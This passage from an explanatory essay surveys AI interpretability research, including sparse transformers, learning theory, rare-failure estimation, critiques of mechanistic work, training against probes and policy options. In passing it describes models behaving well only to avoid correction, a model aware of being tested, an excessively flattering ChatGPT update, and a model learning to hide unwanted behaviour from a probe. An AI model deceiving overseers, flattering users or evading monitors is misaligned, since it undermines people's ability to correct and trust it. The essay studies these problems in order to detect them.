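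The pragmatic approach also accepts partial coverage. The summary of Nanda's July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin suggests that picking up 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would catch 81 per cent of them. That might be enough for a monitor with many chances to notice a problem, but not for one with a single chance.

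Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal view. He compares behavioural tests to print statements, which programmers add to software to see what it is doing. Each yields a little information, whereas a debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model that behaves well might be doing so only to avoid correction. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

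Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards complete understanding. One way is to replace a model's activations with those that the written explanations predict, and check whether the model still performs well. Another, causal scrubbing, is to replace activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The strictest versions of these measures give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but it also shows that the field is far from its goal.

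One reply to his essay questions the goal. The commenter argues that nobody can hold every detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could make the answer wrong. If strong evidence is enough, the commenter sees little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. Research on small networks gives some support to this doubt. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2023 researchers published an explanation of networks trained on group operations (the family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition). In 2024 a second team argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete.

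Critics of the pragmatic approach think its measurable tasks could mislead researchers. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it may drift from the goal it represents. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparisons with methods that don't use a model's internals favour whatever scores well, even if it adds no understanding. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. That is a fair point about great discoveries, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two unproven projects.

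*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* raises the related objection that only ambitious work could produce guarantees, such as proof that an AI honestly reports its beliefs. Nobody has produced such a guarantee for a large language model.

The pragmatic approach would look mistaken if its tools kept succeeding on proxy tasks but missing faults that arose naturally. Companies could check this after each incident by running the tools on the model as it was beforehand. It is harder to show that the ambitious approach has failed, because its supporters can always ask for more time. Gao suggests one useful milestone, an interpretable GPT-1. That model dates from 2018 and has about 117 million weights, slightly fewer than GPT-2 small. If years of well-funded work didn't produce an interpretable model of that size, or if producing one didn't make the next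 any easier, his case would be much weaker.

### Models trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code using a method meant to make them easier to explain. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network.

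The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

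One circuit uses 12 parts and 9 connections to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. Near the start of the model, one signal is positive for any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines which mark the model writes.

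Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of one list inside another. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the cut-off is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model writes only one. The researchers predicted this kind of error from the circuit, then found it in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because few people would think to test list length without having seen the circuit.

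Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both interpretability and capability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

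The researchers also chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task, because its parts have hundreds of other connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a step towards analysis without a chosen task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning of their own, which is not true of the ordinary model used for comparison.

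Gao and his co-authors hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3. If ordinary models contain similar circuits, researchers would know what to look for in them. In early experiments, the team also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, along with a way to translate between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model changed which mark the ordinary model was more likely to produce. A narrow version of this method, trained only on text about deception or refusal, might take little enough compute to be practical for a large model.

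### How structure forms during training

Other researchers study how a network's structure develops. Many of them use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights work equally well. One of its central quantities, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the range of good settings shrinks as the permitted error ε gets smaller. Leaving out a minor correction:

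volume of good settings ∝ ε^λ

In a network with a single weight, *w*, and a permitted error of 0.0001, *w* must lie within 0.01 of zero if the error is w², but only within 0.1 if the error is w⁴. The range of good settings is therefore ten times as wide in the second case. The learning coefficients are ½ and ¼ respectively, and the lower one indicates a simpler solution because the weight needs less precision.

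According to Barez and colleagues, researchers can use the learning coefficient to detect transitions during training and to distinguish between two models with the same loss. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used it on a small language model and found distinct stages in its training. The model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and later formed attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Nanda and colleagues had to explain the finished modular addition network before they could track its circuit. With the learning coefficient, researchers can detect a change in a model before they know what changed.

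But researchers can't tell from a single number what a model has learned or whether it is dangerous, so they still need other tools. They also have to estimate the coefficient by sampling many settings close to the trained weights, which becomes harder in large models. The theory is most informative about an idealised form of statistical learning, and researchers have only partly connected it to how developers train models.

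Some researchers take a more practical approach and try to prevent faults from forming during training. Barez and colleagues describe language models with 6.9 billion weights that developers trained to lack knowledge of biological threats. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps of malicious training on 300 million tokens. The result is impressive, but a model connected to the internet could look up what it hadn't learned.

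### Estimating what a model almost never does

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants formal explanations that a computer can use even if no person can read them. Its researchers call these heuristic arguments because they give a reasoned estimate of what a model will do rather than a mathematical proof. The researchers first assume that events inside the model are independent, then revise the estimate when they find a connection.

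Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three internal conditions occur together, each on one input in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, the chance of failure on any given input is one in a billion, and a developer who tested a million random inputs would almost certainly see nothing wrong. If researchers find from the weights that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a million. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would then fail about 100 times a day, but a million random tests would still have about a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem.

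In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformers. One method concentrated on inputs that made the output more likely, and another extrapolated from the model's internal scores. Both did better than random testing, but the first did best, so the experiment offers only limited support for estimates based on a model's internals.

The models involved are still tiny. In January 2026 the centre announced AlgZoo, a collection of models that had not yet been interpreted even though each has fewer than 1,500 weights. A developer would also have to define which inputs to expect and which outputs count as catastrophic. A catastrophic output is possible to define when it is a particular forbidden word, but much harder to define when it is deception.

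### The case against looking for mechanisms

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that all attempts to explain models part by part start from a mistaken assumption. It compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. The largest models take up terabytes, while a paragraph someone can read and remember takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If an explanation that short could capture a model's behaviour, the essay suggests, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation is also likely to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

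The essay adds that the field's record is poor. In one test, saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences but a different meaning on another. DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format changed slightly. The essay recommends shifting resources from mechanistic interpretability to representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns across many neurons.

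*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) rejects the charge that the field is reductionist. Biologists study mechanisms in cells, organs and whole ecosystems, and none of these levels is the only correct one. By the same reasoning, a pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism. If this argument is right, the dispute is more about how large the parts researchers study should be than about whether to look inside a model.

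Potts answers the argument from complexity by noting that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He thinks they should be easier to understand than living things, whose complexity hasn't deterred biologists. He also lists improvements that came from studying models. Zeiler and Fergus built a better image classifier, and new designs followed the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Some of these improvements came from broad analysis that the critics might not call mechanistic.

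Potts concedes much more on safety. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. As far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the problem without using any circuit or internal warning. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he said, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the short term and invest in interpretability for when those tests started to fail.

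Later results weaken the essay's claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Anthropic got a less favourable and probably more accurate view of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. However, this involved steering the model along broad directions in its activations, which is close to what the essay recommends. The evidence so far therefore supports studying models' internals more strongly than it supports tracing complete circuits.

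The argument about compression is also weaker than it seems, because a developer rarely needs one paragraph that explains everything and can ask for a separate explanation of each important behaviour. But each explanation might still leave out the unusual input that causes a failure. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* similarly argues that errors in the available tools rule out very confident conclusions, but that interpretability is still worth having alongside other safeguards.

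### Understanding that also improves models

Successful interpretability research may also make AI more capable. Potts's examples show that it already has, so his reply to people who call the field useless gives some support to those who think it could be harmful.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes doing this deliberately. The company calls its approach intentional design, and compares the change from ordinary training to the change from selective breeding to genetic engineering. Its researchers first estimate what a training example would teach the model. They take each feature's direction *dᵢ*, measure how closely it lines up with the gradient *g* (the signal that training uses to change the model), and multiply by the feature's activation *fᵢ*:

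scoreᵢ = average over positions of fᵢ(dᵢ·g)

Suppose the model is training on a maths solution written in pirate slang. At one position, the gradient is (0.3, 0.2), the "maths" direction is (1, 0) with an activation of 2, and the "pirate" direction is (0, 1) with an activation of 4. The scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so this example affects the pirate feature more than the maths one. A developer could then choose to keep the maths and discard the slang. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem.

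This could reduce the understanding gap, since developers would know more about what each example had taught a model. It could also let them train capable models with less data, which Goodfire presents as one of the main benefits. The company says it isn't trying to build a general superintelligence or an AI that improves itself, but others could use the same techniques to do so. Some safety researchers reply that if understanding makes training faster, the fastest way to build AI may also become safer. Whether the gap narrows depends on how much interpretability and capabilities each benefit, as in the earlier example with two growth rates.

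Training a model to satisfy a probe could also make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to keep the unwanted behaviour in a form the probe can't detect. Goodfire reports that it reduced hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) by running a probe on a frozen copy of the model and using the probe's readings as a reward. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging, but the result comes from the company itself and covers only one fault.

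Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools during training and keeping others for a final check before release. Tools that need little compute would suit training, because developers have to run them constantly, and slower, more thorough ones would suit the final check. The final check would be less independent if both sets of tools relied on the same assumption, such as that features are directions, because training that got a model past one set might also get it past the other. Developers would also have to resist training on the reserved tools when a model failed the final check shortly before its release.

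If intentional design makes training cheaper, interpretability research could still attract money that safety alone does not bring in, although companies would probably spend that money on the faults that customers notice.

### What governments and companies could do

Public grants would address the shortage of researchers and the lack of commercial incentive for basic research. In 2025 Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. If each cost $500,000 a year, doubling that number would cost about $75 million a year, not counting large experiments. Governments could afford this, though training the researchers would take longer than approving the money. Grants especially suit replications, tests with known answers and learning theory, which few companies can sell. Grants would not give researchers access to the latest models.

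Companies would have to provide that access, and outside researchers could then check published claims on the original models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing this itself. The proposal would help with basic research only if the evaluators could run their own experiments and publish unwelcome results. Even then, researchers would still have to develop any methods they lack, but more people could work on them.

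Legal requirements would mainly address companies' incentives. Amodei's 2025 objection to compulsory interpretability scans is still a good reason for caution, since companies could satisfy a badly chosen measure without understanding their models any better. A law could more safely require companies to report what they examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers write, for example, that they found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring tenth of connections, rather than that none exists. Such reports would discourage false confidence, and a developer that had examined very little would have to admit it.

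Of these options, only slowing capability work directly addresses the difference in speed. It would also give researchers more time to study each model before its successor replaced it. Besides outside evaluators, Amodei's essay called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for international cooperation. Such coordination goes further than his 2025 argument, which relied on export controls to give democracies time. It is also harder to carry out, because each company or country has a reason to continue while the others wait.

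A pause might gain only a modest amount of time. With the invented growth rates used earlier, understanding would double during a one-year pause in capability, but the ratio between them would return to its old level six months after the pause ended. The benefit would last longer if researchers found a method that permanently increased the rate of understanding, which would be more likely if the grants and access were already in place when the pause began.
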